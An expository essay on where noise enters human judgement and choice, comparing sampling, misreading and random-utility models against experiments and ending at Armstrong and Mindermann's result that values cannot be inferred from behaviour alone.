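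Aronowitz also thinks the dispositional reading is more attractive when a sampling method is biased. She compares two kinds of Markov chain. The Metropolis method fixes the step size in advance, while slice sampling adjusts it along the way. Someone who takes three steps from a guess of 10% can't get above 25% with five-point steps, but might reach 70% with twenty-point steps. The person's final estimate depends heavily on step size, so an explanation that mentions only the underlying distribution leaves out much of what produced that estimate.

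But bias doesn't always favour the dispositional reading. People who saw a wheel stop at 65 gave higher estimates of the African share of UN membership than people who saw it stop at 10. If the anchor is part of the tendency, the dispositional reading implies that the wheel changed their credences. It seems at least as natural to say that they had much the same opinion about the UN whichever number they saw, and that the wheel distorted how they expressed it, particularly since most of them would agree that the wheel was irrelevant.

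Noise is easier to deal with than bias because it averages out over repeated samples. This suggests a test of whether the diner has a stable ranking. Suppose she makes 1,000 separate comparisons on each menu and orders whichever dish wins most of them. If she keeps favouring aubergine 55% of the time on the short menu and Xi'an noodles 60% of the time on the long one, she will order a different dish from each menu more than 99% of the time. Extra thought will have made her reversals more reliable, and a structural theorist will have to explain them by a bias that changes with the menu. But in the noisy-calculation model, reversals disappear as the calculation becomes more accurate, so careful thought should make her choices from the two menus agree. A dispositional theorist could describe either result, but only the disappearance of reversals fits a stable ranking seen through simple noise.

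### Hidden values or numbers on a page

Aronowitz describes the structural agent as having limited knowledge of her own values and beliefs. In the model that Howes and colleagues fitted to Wedell's experiment, the agent is mainly unsure about the value of a prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, which anyone could work out with a calculator. She also compares the chances and prizes stated in the problem, and the model treats two chances as equal if they are within 0.011 of each other and two prizes as equal if they are within $1.10.

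In this experiment, then, the noise affects her judgement of the gambles. She wants as much money as she can get, and in the model she knows this. Her choices vary because she is unsure which gamble will serve that aim best.

This makes it much easier to choose between the readings. The ranking of the gambles by expected value is a fact about the gambles, and it becomes her ranking only because she wants money. If we instead called her tendency to favour one gamble her "preference", we would have to say that someone who wants money and miscalculates prefers the worse gamble. We can use the word that way, but if she would change her choice as soon as she saw the correct figures, it is more natural to say that she made a mistake.

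Aronowitz sets aside uncertainty about outcomes because she thinks the problems used to study preference reversals involve little or none. That is true of her restaurant example, where a diner who orders noodles is certain to get them. But in Wedell's experiment, someone who chose the gamble with an 83% chance of winning $12 would have a 17% chance of winning nothing.

In parts of their paper, Howes and colleagues come closer to her interpretation. They describe the agent's calculation as a noisy estimate of its own subjective expected utility, and they mention that people may be uncertain about their preferences. Their argument that B has a 2/3 chance of being better than A, given that B is better than D, also concerns utilities directly. It assumes an agent that starts out knowing nothing about how much it values the options and learns only that it values B more than D. But this agent makes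 no comparison errors and attempts no calculation, and Howes and colleagues did not fit this version of the argument to anyone's choices. So the evidence from Wedell's experiment doesn't show that people are unsure of their own values.

The 2/3 argument also doesn't quite fit the diner. She has always thought Xi'an noodles tastier than Lanzhou noodles, so the longer menu can at most remind her of what she already knows about her tastes. To explain why she changes her mind, a structural theorist has to add that she fails to use this knowledge until the menu reminds her of it. This claim about memory is plausible, but it isn't part of the 2/3 argument.

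Aronowitz's argument still holds despite this difficulty, but it has less experimental support. She acknowledges that she modified both models to make their mathematics match, and the individuation problem arises for any agent whose values affect her choices only through noise. Studies of gambles don't establish that people are such agents. The argument needs fewer changes for credences, because Icard's samples already come from a model in the walker's head. A record of past weather could show that the walker's credence in rain is too high, but not whether that credence is a number she reads inaccurately or a tendency to imagine rain.

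## Experiments on where noise enters judgement

Experiments can help to show where the noise in people's judgements comes from, though they may not settle what to call the diner's preference. Sanborn and colleagues distinguish three kinds of noise by when they arise. Sensory noise comes before the main thinking, computational noise during it, and response noise after it. Someone weighing one of Wedell's gambles might misread a 0.83 chance as 0.88 (sensory noise), wrongly multiply 0.83 by $12 to get $9.20 (computational noise), or decide on one gamble but press the key for the other (response noise).

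Psychologists often assume that people reason exactly and that random error is added at the end. If so, people's inconsistency would be evidence about their perception and movements, but very little about their beliefs. If most of the noise is computational, however, the reasoning itself gives different results on different occasions.

### Repeating the same problem

To find out whether a person always gets a problem wrong or slipped once, an experimenter can set the problem again. Suppose someone gets 30% of the problems in a test wrong, then takes the same test again without recognising it. If a fixed bias caused all their mistakes, they will give the same answers the second time. If they had an independent 30% chance of slipping on every problem, their two answers will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them. Agreement between 58% and 100% suggests a mixture of bias and random slips.

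Asking a person the same questions twice can separate her random errors from her fixed biases only if she doesn't remember her first answers, because memory would make random errors look fixed. Her biases also have to stay the same, because a change of strategy between the two tests would look like random error.

*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to a kind of card game. People saw between 2 and 16 cards, at about three a second, each with a striped pattern at some angle. All the cards in a sequence came from one deck, and the person had to say which deck it was. In the two-deck version, the angles in one deck were scattered widely around a 45° tilt to one side, and the angles in the other deck around a 45° tilt to the opposite side. A single card was weak evidence, so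 an ideal agent would add up the evidence from all of them.

Varying the number of cards in a sequence helps separate the kinds of noise. Noise in choosing the response enters once per sequence, whereas noise in seeing or weighing the cards builds up with each card. People's departures from the ideal choices grew roughly in proportion to the number of cards, so response noise could not be the main cause.

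Poor eyesight couldn't be the main cause either. If it had caused so many errors, people could have reliably told angles apart only when they differed by at least about 19° in the two-deck game and about 23° in the three-deck game, even though both games used the same kind of patterns. In a second experiment, a tone sometimes told people to judge only the last card, and they could then reliably detect differences of about 2.4°.

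Later writers quote two figures from this work, "about 90%" and "two thirds", which measure different things.

| What Drugowitsch and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of choice variability that arises in weighing the evidence, as opposed to seeing the cards or choosing a response | 89% (first experiment), 96% (second) |
| Share of the shortfall from ideal choice that is random, as opposed to a fixed bias | 67.5% (two decks), 63.2% (three decks) |

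The second row comes from a third experiment, which showed each sequence twice at different times. Nobody reported noticing the repeats. The random share includes sensory and response noise, which together make up less than a tenth of the total shortfall. The fixed biases included giving too much weight to the latest cards and to angles near the vertical or horizontal. The split between random error and fixed bias was much the same whether the two showings of a sequence came close together or far apart, so a slow change of strategy probably doesn't explain the random part.

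These experiments are small, with 22, 17 and 18 people in the analyses, and the cards went by quickly. Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the random errors. The running total might degrade while people hold it in mind, in which case showing the cards faster should reduce the noise. People might instead not finish processing one card before the next arrives, in which case showing the cards faster should increase it. Or the brain might be estimating the evidence from a few samples, as Icard would expect. The experiments establish that the noise is in the thinking, but not which of these processes produces it.

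### Looking longer, learning and knowing one's own noise

The share of the shortfall caused by imperfect computation depends on the task. Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, asked thirty people whether one of four tilted ellipses was a target. Targets tended to tilt clockwise and the others anticlockwise, but in most versions of the task the angles overlapped, so even a perfect observer would sometimes be wrong. When the ellipses stayed on the screen until people answered, imperfect computation caused 92.6% of the loss in performance. When they appeared for only 67 milliseconds, it caused 27.0%, and sensory noise caused the rest.

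These percentages are not comparable with the two thirds in the card game. Stengård and van den Berg count any fault in the computation as an imperfection, including a mistaken belief about how much the angles vary. In their simulations, such mistakes affected choices in much the same way as random noise, so their model cannot separate the two.

Sanborn and colleagues describe research by Charles Findling and colleagues in which people repeatedly chose between options whose rewards changed gradually. The model that best matched their choices placed the computational noise in the learning step. Suppose a learner values an option at 50 points, receives 70 from it, and means to move her estimate halfway, to 60. With noise she may end up at 57 or 64, and larger revisions bring larger errors. Unlike a slip of the finger, which affects one choice, this error stays in her memory and affects later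 choices.

Later work found that such noise can help when rewards are volatile. Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that it might do little harm there because a learner in a changing world should become less sure of her old estimates anyway, and random drift has a similar effect.

Findling's result is a problem for the view that learned values are fixed quantities that people read through noise. Once the learner's estimate has drifted to 57, she no longer has an accurate 60 in her head to read. A structural theorist can reply, as with Wedell's gambles, that only her beliefs about how to get points are noisy, but that reply is harder to make when the learned value is a liking for aubergine.

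A noisy thinker can still do well if she knows how far to trust her thinking. The noisy-calculation model of Howes and colleagues assumes that she does, since she has to weigh her unreliable calculations against her comparisons of features. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) tested this self-knowledge by asking people to judge the average tilt of eight striped patches. The researchers made the task harder by making either the patches fainter or their angles more varied. Each change reduced accuracy by about 12%.

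On some trials, people got a hint that was right 75% of the time. Compared with the easy condition, they relied on it more when the patches were faint, as they should have, but less when the angles varied. In another experiment, people could decline to judge the patches and take a 75% chance of being marked correct. They chose to judge patches with varied angles more often than faint ones, although they were no more accurate on them. Herce Castañón and colleagues conclude that people allow for noise in what they see but are unaware of the noise that their own averaging adds.

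Averaging angles is very different from choosing between gambles. But if people are equally unaware of the noise in their arithmetic, they will trust their calculations too much and make too little use of the decoy. That might help explain why Howes and colleagues' model predicted more reversals than Wedell found.

### The shape of the noise

Models usually assume that errors follow a bell curve and that each is independent of the last. Sanborn and colleagues argue that neither is generally true. In one experiment they describe, people tried to tap a key every three seconds, up to a thousand times. Most intervals differed only slightly from the one before, but a few differed enormously, a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed. On a bell curve, about one change in 740 lies three or more standard deviations below the average. In the tapping data, about one in 740 lay about five or more standard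 deviations below it, which on a bell curve would happen about once in 3.5 million changes.

The errors also depended on one another over long stretches, a pattern known as long-range autocorrelation. Someone tapping slowly tended to keep tapping slowly for a while. Large changes tended to follow large changes, though their direction was hard to predict. Researchers have found similar drift in response times on many tasks, where it can account for more of the variation than the experimenter's manipulations do.

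If a person's errors drift, it is harder to recover a settled credence by averaging their answers. Averaging a hundred consecutive answers removes much less noise than averaging a hundred independent ones. Drift also affects the method of repeating problems, since two answers given close together may agree only because the same drift affected both.

Sampling could explain the drift, since successive samples from a Markov chain resemble each other. To explain the rare large jumps too, Sanborn and colleagues propose that the mind runs several chains at once. One explores the real distribution, while the others explore flattened versions of it, where the unlikely regions between clusters are easier to cross. The chains sometimes swap places, which makes the main one jump to a distant possibility. This method reproduces the drift, the jumps and the clustering of large changes, but its jumps may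 only be as large as people's if the distribution is itself heavy-tailed. In a task where people predicted prices, it described the great majority of them better than models without sampling.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks in which people produce a number, such as a time or a price. Choices between two options reveal much less about the shape of the noise, because very different kinds of noise lead to similar choices. So it is unclear whether the diner's errors also have heavy tails.

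### Misreading or sensible correction

When people estimate the same probability several times, their answers vary most near 50% and least near 0% and 100%. We would expect this if they counted how often the event occurs in a few remembered or imagined cases. But simple counting would give the right answer on average, whereas people's estimates are systematically too close to the middle, a bias psychologists call conservatism. For example, people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones.

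Costello and Watts (2018), in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, attribute it to misreading. They assume that people sample cases and count them, but have a chance d of miscounting each case, for instance by remembering a dry day as rainy. They use d to cover many sources of error, including faulty recall and the influence of context. If the underlying probability of rain is p, a case counts as rainy when it is rainy and read correctly, or dry and misread. The average estimate is therefore

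(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

If p is 0.1 and d is 0.1, the average estimate is 0.18. If p is 0.9, it is 0.82.

In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Jian-Qiao Zhu, Sanborn and Chater explain the same pattern without any misreading. A person who remembers buying one lottery ticket, which lost, would be foolish to conclude that winning is impossible. She can allow for the small sample by adding β imaginary cases in which the event happened and β in which it didn't. If she draws N real cases, her average estimate is

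(Np + β) / (N + 2β)

With eight cases and β = 1, an event with a probability of 0.1 gets an average estimate of (0.8 + 1)/10 = 0.18, as before. The two formulas agree whenever d = β/(N + 2β), because 1 − 2d is then N/(N + 2β). The same average estimates can therefore come from a faulty memory or from a sensible correction.

The correction improves accuracy but makes the person's answers incoherent. Suppose you are at a village fair, about to throw a ball at a coconut on a stick. You recall one earlier throw, which knocked the coconut off.

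| Judgement | Simple counting | With β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The ball hits the coconut | 1 | 2/3 |
| It hits the coconut and knocks it off | 1 | 2/3 |
| It hits the coconut but doesn't knock it off | 0 | 1/3 |

The probability of a hit should equal the sum of the two rows below it. Simple counting satisfies this rule, but the corrected answers in those two rows add up to 1 instead of 2/3. The corrected answers are still more accurate on average. If an event is equally likely to have any probability from 0 to 1, simple counting from a single case has an average squared error of 1/6, and the correction reduces it to 1/18.

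Zhu and colleagues answer the charge of incoherence by saying that someone who draws fresh samples for each question will be incoherent anyway. This is true of individual answers, but with simple counting the incoherence would disappear on average, whereas with the correction it remains. Accuracy doesn't require this incoherence either. You could add one imaginary case to each of the three possible outcomes: a miss, a hit that leaves the coconut in place and a hit that knocks it off. The three judgements in the table would then be 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which are coherent. The incoherence comes from applying the same correction to every question without considering how the questions are related. Doing so may be a reasonable way to save effort, but that is a different defence from accuracy.

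Both models explain why the errors disappear in some sums. If you add the probability of ice to the probability of frost, then subtract the probability of both and the probability of at least one, the answer should be zero. Each estimate contains an unwanted d, but two estimates are added and two subtracted, so the d's cancel. People's average answers come close to zero. In the coconut sum, two estimates are added and only one subtracted, so one d is left over. With one case and β = 1, d is 1/3, which is exactly the excess.

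The models can also produce the conjunction fallacy systematically, which chance differences between samples couldn't do. Suppose A has a probability of 0.1 and "A and B" has a probability of 0.08. Checking each case for two things takes more effort, so a person may draw only four cases for the conjunction instead of the eight she draws for A. With β = 1, her average estimate for the conjunction is (0.32 + 1)/6 = 0.22, compared with 0.18 for A alone. Costello and Watts get the same result by assuming that people misread conjunctions more often.

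### Two tests of the rival models

Conditional probabilities offered a first way to tell the models apart. Suppose ice and frost each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.08. The probability of ice given frost is then 0.8. In the Bayesian sampler model, a person imagines only frosty days and corrects the count as usual, so with d = 0.1 her average estimate is 0.74. In the original noise model, she recalls all kinds of days, picks out those she reads as frosty, and counts how many of them she also reads as icy. Since frost is rare, half of the days she reads as frosty had no frost, and her average estimate is about 0.43.

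Zhu and colleagues tested the noise model against the Bayesian sampler by asking 59 people about English weather, using one pair of rare and closely related descriptions ("icy" and "frosty") and one pair of common ones ("normal" and "typical"). They combined the answers into four sums for each pair. The noise model predicts that all eight sums equal zero, but seven differed from zero in the direction that the Bayesian sampler predicts. The sampler also best described the average answers of 40 of the 59 people, compared with 18 for the noise model and one for simple counting.

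A second experiment asked 84 people about more weakly related pairs, such as "cold" and "rainy". The models make nearly the same predictions for these sums, which came out close to zero. The sampler still described the average answers of 52 people better than the other models did.

The spread of each person's answers gave a less clear result. Assuming people drew at most 17 cases per judgement, the sampler fitted the spread better in both experiments. When larger samples were allowed, the models fitted about equally well in the first experiment, and the noise model fitted better in the second. People also tend to round their answers to the nearest 5% or 10%, which affects both the average and the spread.

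The test of conditional probabilities was less decisive than it looked, because a slightly modified noise model can match the sampler's averages there too. In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues therefore looked at how the spread of a person's answers depends on the average answer.

Consider an event that never happens in the person's sample. On the noise model with eight cases and d = 0.1, she sometimes misreads a case, so her answers average 10% and vary by about 11 percentage points. On the Bayesian sampler with β = 1, she counts zero out of eight and answers 10% every time. In general, if m is her average answer, the models predict these variances:

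- Noise model: m(1 − m) / N
- Bayesian sampler: [m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)] / N

Sundh and colleagues applied this test to the two earlier experiments and two new ones, including one on future events such as an early general election. All four showed the lower variance that the sampler predicts. People appeared to draw about three to seven cases per judgement, and β was around 0.3. With β at 0.3, a person who recalled three rainy days out of three would put the chance of rain at about 92%.

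This is better evidence for a correction than the average answers were, but it is mainly evidence about groups. The effect was statistically significant for only 76 of the 323 individuals, which Sundh and colleagues expected because each person answered each question only three times. Rounding could also produce part of the pattern, since someone who rounds every low estimate to 5% will show no variation in those estimates. Finding a correction also doesn't rule out misreading, because a person could both misread cases and correct for small samples.

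The rival models can be tested against each other. One puts the error before the count and the other puts an adjustment after it, so they can predict the same averages but different spreads. But even a clear result would not settle which number to call the walker's credence. If 10% of the cases she draws are rainy and she answers 18% on average, we still have to choose between 0.1 and 0.18. Icard would presumably choose 0.1 if she is correcting for a small sample, because that is how often she samples rain. If she is misreading dry days as rainy, he would first have to decide whether a misread day counts as a sample of rain.

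### Inconsistent choices in the scanner

In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) also looked for the source of noise in the brain, scanning 33 people while they made up to 108 choices each. In each choice, a person divided tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random, could pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts kept changing. Nobody was perfectly consistent, but people were far more consistent than simulated players who chose at random.

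Kurtz-David and colleagues measured how inconsistent a choice was by calculating how much the person's overall inconsistency fell when they left that choice out. In three brain regions that previous studies had linked to value (the ventromedial prefrontal, anterior cingulate and posterior cingulate cortex), activity was higher during more inconsistent choices. It was also higher when the person chose an option worth more to her.

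Brain regions involved in valuing things are more active when people choose badly. Kurtz-David and colleagues explain this with a random utility model, in which the brain's valuation of each option fluctuates around an average. If one option is worth 7 on average and another 2, a person will choose the second only when its valuation has jumped above that of the first. Bad choices therefore tend to coincide with unusually high valuations. This explanation assumes that large upward jumps are more common than large downward ones, as they are in much neural activity.

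The researchers also checked for sensory and response noise. In separate tasks, people moved a cursor to a marked point or to a pair of numbers. Those who were less precise were not significantly more inconsistent in their choices, and no brain region's activity varied with both imprecise movement and inconsistency. The main result held after the researchers accounted for how hard each choice was and how confident the person was likely to be. Other studies have found that patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex choose less consistently, which suggests that consistent choice depends on this area.

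The result depends on how inconsistency is measured. The main measure assumes a particular form of utility function. A second form gave similar results, but Kurtz-David and colleagues found no brain activity related to a simpler measure that only counted violations of consistency. They attribute this to the simpler measure, which gave 73% of choices a score of zero. That is plausible, but the finding then rests on a measure that assumes each person has a utility function from which she departs.

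Scans like these can help locate the noise, and here they point to noise in valuation more than to errors in hand movement or misread numbers. They show much less about its cause. Kurtz-David and colleagues accept that the fluctuations could come from wandering attention, changing rules of thumb or the random firing of neurons. The scans also cannot show whether "preference" should refer to a person's average valuation or to her tendency to vary around it.

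## What noisy choices can reveal about values

To learn what people value, economists usually take a record of choices, such as which gamble each person took from each pair, and infer a utility function from it. Since nobody chooses with perfect consistency, they also have to assume something about how people err. Different assumptions lead them to infer different values from the same choices, and without any assumption, any values would fit any behaviour.

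### Three places to put the error

A gamble pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise, and the alternative is $5 for certain. This example comes from Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*. The gamble pays $6.90 on average, but a cautious person may still prefer the $5. Economists often represent caution by giving m dollars a utility of

u(m) = m^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

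where r is the person's risk aversion. (When r is 1, the utility is log m.) If r is 0, utility is just money. The higher r is, the less an extra dollar matters to someone who already has many. The gamble and the $5 are equally good when r is about 0.19, and anyone more risk-averse than that prefers the $5.

The most common approach puts the error after the person has valued both options. In a random utility model, she has a fixed r, adds a random amount to the utility of each option, and takes the option with the higher total. Let D be the expected utility of the gamble minus the utility of the $5. With the usual kind of error,

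P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λD))

where λ is her precision. The larger λ is, the smaller her errors.

A random preference model instead puts the error in the utility function. Her risk aversion varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value r, and each time she takes whichever option is better for her at that moment. She therefore takes the gamble whenever her risk aversion happens to fall below 0.19. If it varies according to a similar curve,

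P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(0.19 − r)))

The error can also come earlier, in how she perceives the amounts. Woodford (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making*, describes a model he developed with Khaw and Li. A person chooses between a prize X with probability p and a certain amount C. She wants as much money as possible on average, but has only a noisy impression of each amount. Because she knows this, she adjusts each impression towards the amounts she usually meets. The model predicts that

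P(gamble) = Φ( [log(X/C) − log(1/p)/β] / (ν√2) )

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z, and ν is the size of the noise. The adjustment factor is β = σ²/(σ² + ν²), where σ measures how widely the amounts vary. With no noise, β is 1 and she makes no adjustment.

Woodford fits the model to an experiment that Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee published in 1951, with σ at 0.26 and ν at 0.07, so β is about 0.93. Suppose a person with these values can have $5 for certain or a half chance of $10. The two are worth the same on average, but after her adjustment the $10 seems only about 1.91 times as large as the $5, and she takes the gamble just 31% of the time. The prize would have to be about $10.50 for her to gamble half of the time, so she looks risk-averse even though she is only trying to make as much money as she can on average.

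How an adviser should help a person depends on which model of her choices is right. If she dislikes risk, the adviser should help her avoid it, but if she misjudges amounts, she needs help calculating them.

Woodford gives several reasons to think that noisy perception explains at least some apparent risk aversion. The formula contains only the ratio of X to C, so multiplying both by the same number should leave her choices unchanged. Khaw and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. In a random utility model whose errors stay the same size, higher stakes would usually change her choices. People whose choices were noisier also tended to be more risk-averse. The formula predicts this, because doubling ν to 0.14 raises the prize she needs from about $10.50 to about $12.20. A model with separate numbers for risk aversion and error gives no reason to expect the two to be correlated.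 Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber also found that people's valuations of lotteries became more biased when the odds were harder to work out.

These results don't show that all the error comes early, and Woodford accepts that people may also make mistakes when they compare options.

### When one gamble is better on every count

People who choose twice between the same two gambles of similar expected value switch about 25% of the time, according to a review that Sanborn and colleagues describe. Some of these switches could be real changes of mind, since people tend to choose more cautiously as an experiment goes on. But after researchers allowed for this trend, more than 14% of repeated choices were still inconsistent.

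As an example, Sanborn and colleagues note that people are much more consistent when one gamble dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount and a better chance of reaching some amounts.

| Gamble | Chance of £30 | Chance of £10 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| Worse | 10% | 15% | 75% |

In two experiments with choices of this kind, people were inconsistent only 2.39% and 5.48% of the time.

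Such a large drop is hard to explain with a random utility model. The better gamble is worth £5.50 on average and the worse one £4.50. If someone values money by its amount and has a λ of 1, the model predicts that she takes the worse gamble 27% of the time. It makes the same prediction for a choice between £4.50 for certain and an 11% chance of £50, because the difference in value is again £1. The prediction depends only on the size of that difference, so it doesn't reflect how easy the first comparison is.

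A random preference model explains the drop without additional assumptions. The better gamble's expected utility exceeds the other's by 0.05 × (u(£30) − u(£10)), which is positive for anyone who prefers more money to less. So she always picks the better gamble, however much her risk aversion varies. Sanborn and colleagues regard this as simpler than adding a special process for noticing dominance or letting the size of errors depend on the pair of gambles.

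The random preference model predicts that people never pick the dominated gamble, but sometimes they do. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, conclude that a good model needs both kinds of error. Very little error after valuation would be enough. If people pressed the wrong key on 1% to 3% of trials, they would switch about as often as they did in the two experiments.

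Noisy perception of amounts alone predicts choices poorly here. If we extend the formula to guaranteed amounts by setting p to 1, it predicts that someone with the noise level Woodford estimated would choose $10 over $10.50 about 31% of the time. Hardly anyone would do this with both numbers in front of them. People can presumably see that 10.50 is more than 10 without forming an impression of either amount, much as the agent in Howes and colleagues' model both calculates and compares features directly.

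The evidence on dominance therefore fits models with varying preferences better than models that add errors to fixed preferences, as long as the varying-preference models also allow for occasional mistakes. It doesn't settle whether a person's preference is her typical attitude to risk or the whole spread of her attitudes.

### How caution can look like recklessness

Random utility models are still the standard way to estimate risk aversion, but Apesteguia and Ballester found that these models can predict a higher chance of gambling for a more cautious person. The table gives the predicted chance of taking the gamble on $60 instead of the certain $5, with λ set to 1 in both models.

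| Risk aversion r | Random utility | Random preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 36% |
| 1 | 23% | 31% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 44% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | less than 0.1% |

The two models use λ differently, so only the direction of change in each column matters. Under random preference, the chance of gambling keeps falling as people become more cautious. Under random utility, it falls until r reaches about 0.75 and then rises towards 50%. Someone with an r of 10 strongly prefers the $5 by any ordinary standard, but the random utility model predicts that she will gamble nearly half the time.

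This happens because utilities get closer together as r rises. When r is 0.75, the utilities of $1 and $5 are 4 and 5.98. When r is 5, they are −0.25 and −0.0004, so the gap falls from 1.98 to 0.25. The errors stay the same size and are now much larger than the gap.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this is a general problem. In a random utility model, the chance of gambling rises and falls with D. For cautious people D is negative, since they prefer the safe option, but it approaches zero as r grows without limit. D must therefore rise at some point, and the chance of gambling must rise with it. The proof applies to the two most common formulas for risk-averse utility, and to every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither dominates.

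An economist who sees someone take this gamble a third of the time therefore can't tell whether that person's r is about 0.32 or about 2. Very cautious people are also likely to look less cautious than they are. When Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment, they estimated the group's risk aversion at 0.66 with the random utility model and 0.75 with the random preference model. For the most cautious people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

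The same thing can happen with impatience. Suppose someone receives $15,000 a year and can raise that to either $20,000 in year 5 or $21,000 in year 10. A random utility model predicts that greater impatience will make her *more* likely to wait for the $21,000 once her annual discount rate exceeds 19%. This rarely matters, because few experiments involve such long delays. On the experimental data, the two models gave discount rates of 27% and 26%.

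A defender of random utility can reply that λ need not be the same for everyone. Someone with an r of 5 and a λ of 10 takes the gamble only about 10% of the time, as a very cautious person should. However, someone with an r of 0.5 and a λ of 2 takes it exactly as often, so the economist needs choices between other gambles to tell them apart. Conte and Hey (2026) argue in *REDRUM* that the problem comes from how economists specify the errors. In their simulations, estimates can go wrong if the economist assumes the same error size for tasks with very different scales of utility, but they become stable again if the error size can vary between groups of tasks. Letting it vary makes random utility models safer to use, though it doesn't help them with dominance.

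### Two kinds of error at once

Bhatia and Loomes show that when people's preferences vary and they also make mistakes afterwards, they can end up choosing what they usually prefer no more than half the time. This can happen even when both kinds of error are symmetrical, so that we might expect them to cancel out.

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. Her utility for m dollars is m^a, so she is risk-averse when a is below 1. If a varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 across occasions, it is below 1 on 60% of them, and she prefers the $5 on those occasions. But if a typical amount of error affects her choice after she has valued the options, she takes the gamble 53% of the time.

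Her preferences for the gamble are stronger than her preferences for the $5. When a is 1.4, the gamble is better by about 3 units of utility, and she takes it 95% of the time. When a is 0.4, the $5 is better by 0.65 units, and she takes the money 66% of the time. She therefore makes mistakes more often when she prefers the safe $5 than when she prefers the gamble.

Comparing groups of people by how often they gamble can therefore be misleading. In Bhatia and Loomes's example, a man takes this gamble 53% of the time and a woman 47%. If his preferences vary as described and hers don't vary at all, his typical a is about 0.9 and hers is about 0.95, so he is more cautious even though he gambles more often. Bhatia and Loomes don't say that published differences between groups arise in this way, and they expect the size of the effect to vary from case to case.

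### When the noise is a wrong utility function

A model with the wrong form of utility function will make prediction errors even if the person choosing has made no mistakes. For example, a diner who always orders the second-cheapest dish is perfectly predictable, but her choices would look erratic under a model that assumes she orders by taste. Economists nonetheless often treat the size of the error in a fitted model as a measure of how carefully someone chooses.

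Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, looked for this problem in four studies with 1,650 participants in total. Each study used the same kind of task as Kurtz-David and colleagues' brain-scanning experiment, in which people divided money between two accounts at varying exchange rates and only one account could pay out. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi fitted a random utility model to each person's choices. The model used the risk-aversion formula above and could give extra weight to the worse outcome.

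They then separately measured each person's inconsistency, which is how far their choices were from fitting *any* sensible utility function, and misfit, which is how much worse the fit became with this particular function. Both helped to predict how noisy a person seemed in the fitted model. Among 208 people whose choices showed no inconsistency, those whose choices fitted the function less well still seemed noisier.

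To test the result on new people, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi worked out the relationship from 235 people in three of the studies, then used it to predict the estimated noise of 535 members of a Dutch panel. Inconsistency and misfit together accounted for 81.6% of the variation in estimated noise between members (R² = 0.816), and inconsistency alone accounted for 33.0%. Neither figure measures how well the model predicted people's choices.

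Some connection between misfit and noise was inevitable, since both measures came from the same choices and both are large when the utility function fits badly. The useful finding is how much of the noise is explained by misfit. A simulation by Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi shows the mechanism more clearly. Some simulated people followed the fitted utility function, while others followed a rule of thumb of putting the same amount in both accounts, up to ten tokens, and then everything else in the cheaper one. Both groups were given small errors that made them equally consistent. The estimated noise was 0.034 for the first group and 0.217 for the second.

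Inconsistency still matters, since people who did better on tests of reasoning or intelligence had less estimated noise, and most of this link disappeared once Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi accounted for inconsistency. The study also covers only one kind of task and one family of utility functions, and the model gave usable estimates for just 906 people. But it creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to measure the noise in the structural model of the mind, because they must decide what form a person's preferences take before they can tell how far that person's choices stray from them.

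### Any values fit any behaviour

We cannot avoid this difficulty by inferring a person's values and errors from the data alone, without assuming anything about the form of either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

We can describe a person with three terms from computer science. Her policy lists what she would do in every situation. Her reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much she values taking it. Her planner is whatever turns her reward function into a policy, including all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. If R is her reward function and p is her planner, her policy is p(R). An observer sees the policy and wants to know R.

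The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. The proof uses a planner p that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call the proof trivial, but it shows that more observations can't help, because the observer in the theorem already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Economists are used to milder versions of this problem. For instance, they can't tell from someone's choices whether her utilities are 1 and 2 or 10 and 20, but her preferences are the same on both scales. In the theorem, the observer can't even tell whether she wants something or wants to avoid it.

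Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme explanations that fit any policy. Suppose a diner always orders aubergine from the short menu and Xi'an noodles from the long one.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing | 0 for every order | Orders aubergine from the short menu and noodles from the long one, whatever the rewards |
| She is perfectly rational | 1 for each order she makes, 0 for any other | Picks the order with the highest reward |
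| She is perfectly irrational | −1 for each order she makes, 0 for any other | Picks the order with the lowest reward |

Nobody would take these explanations seriously. We usually reject a silly theory that fits the data because a simpler one fits equally well, so we might hope that simplicity would rule these out too.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

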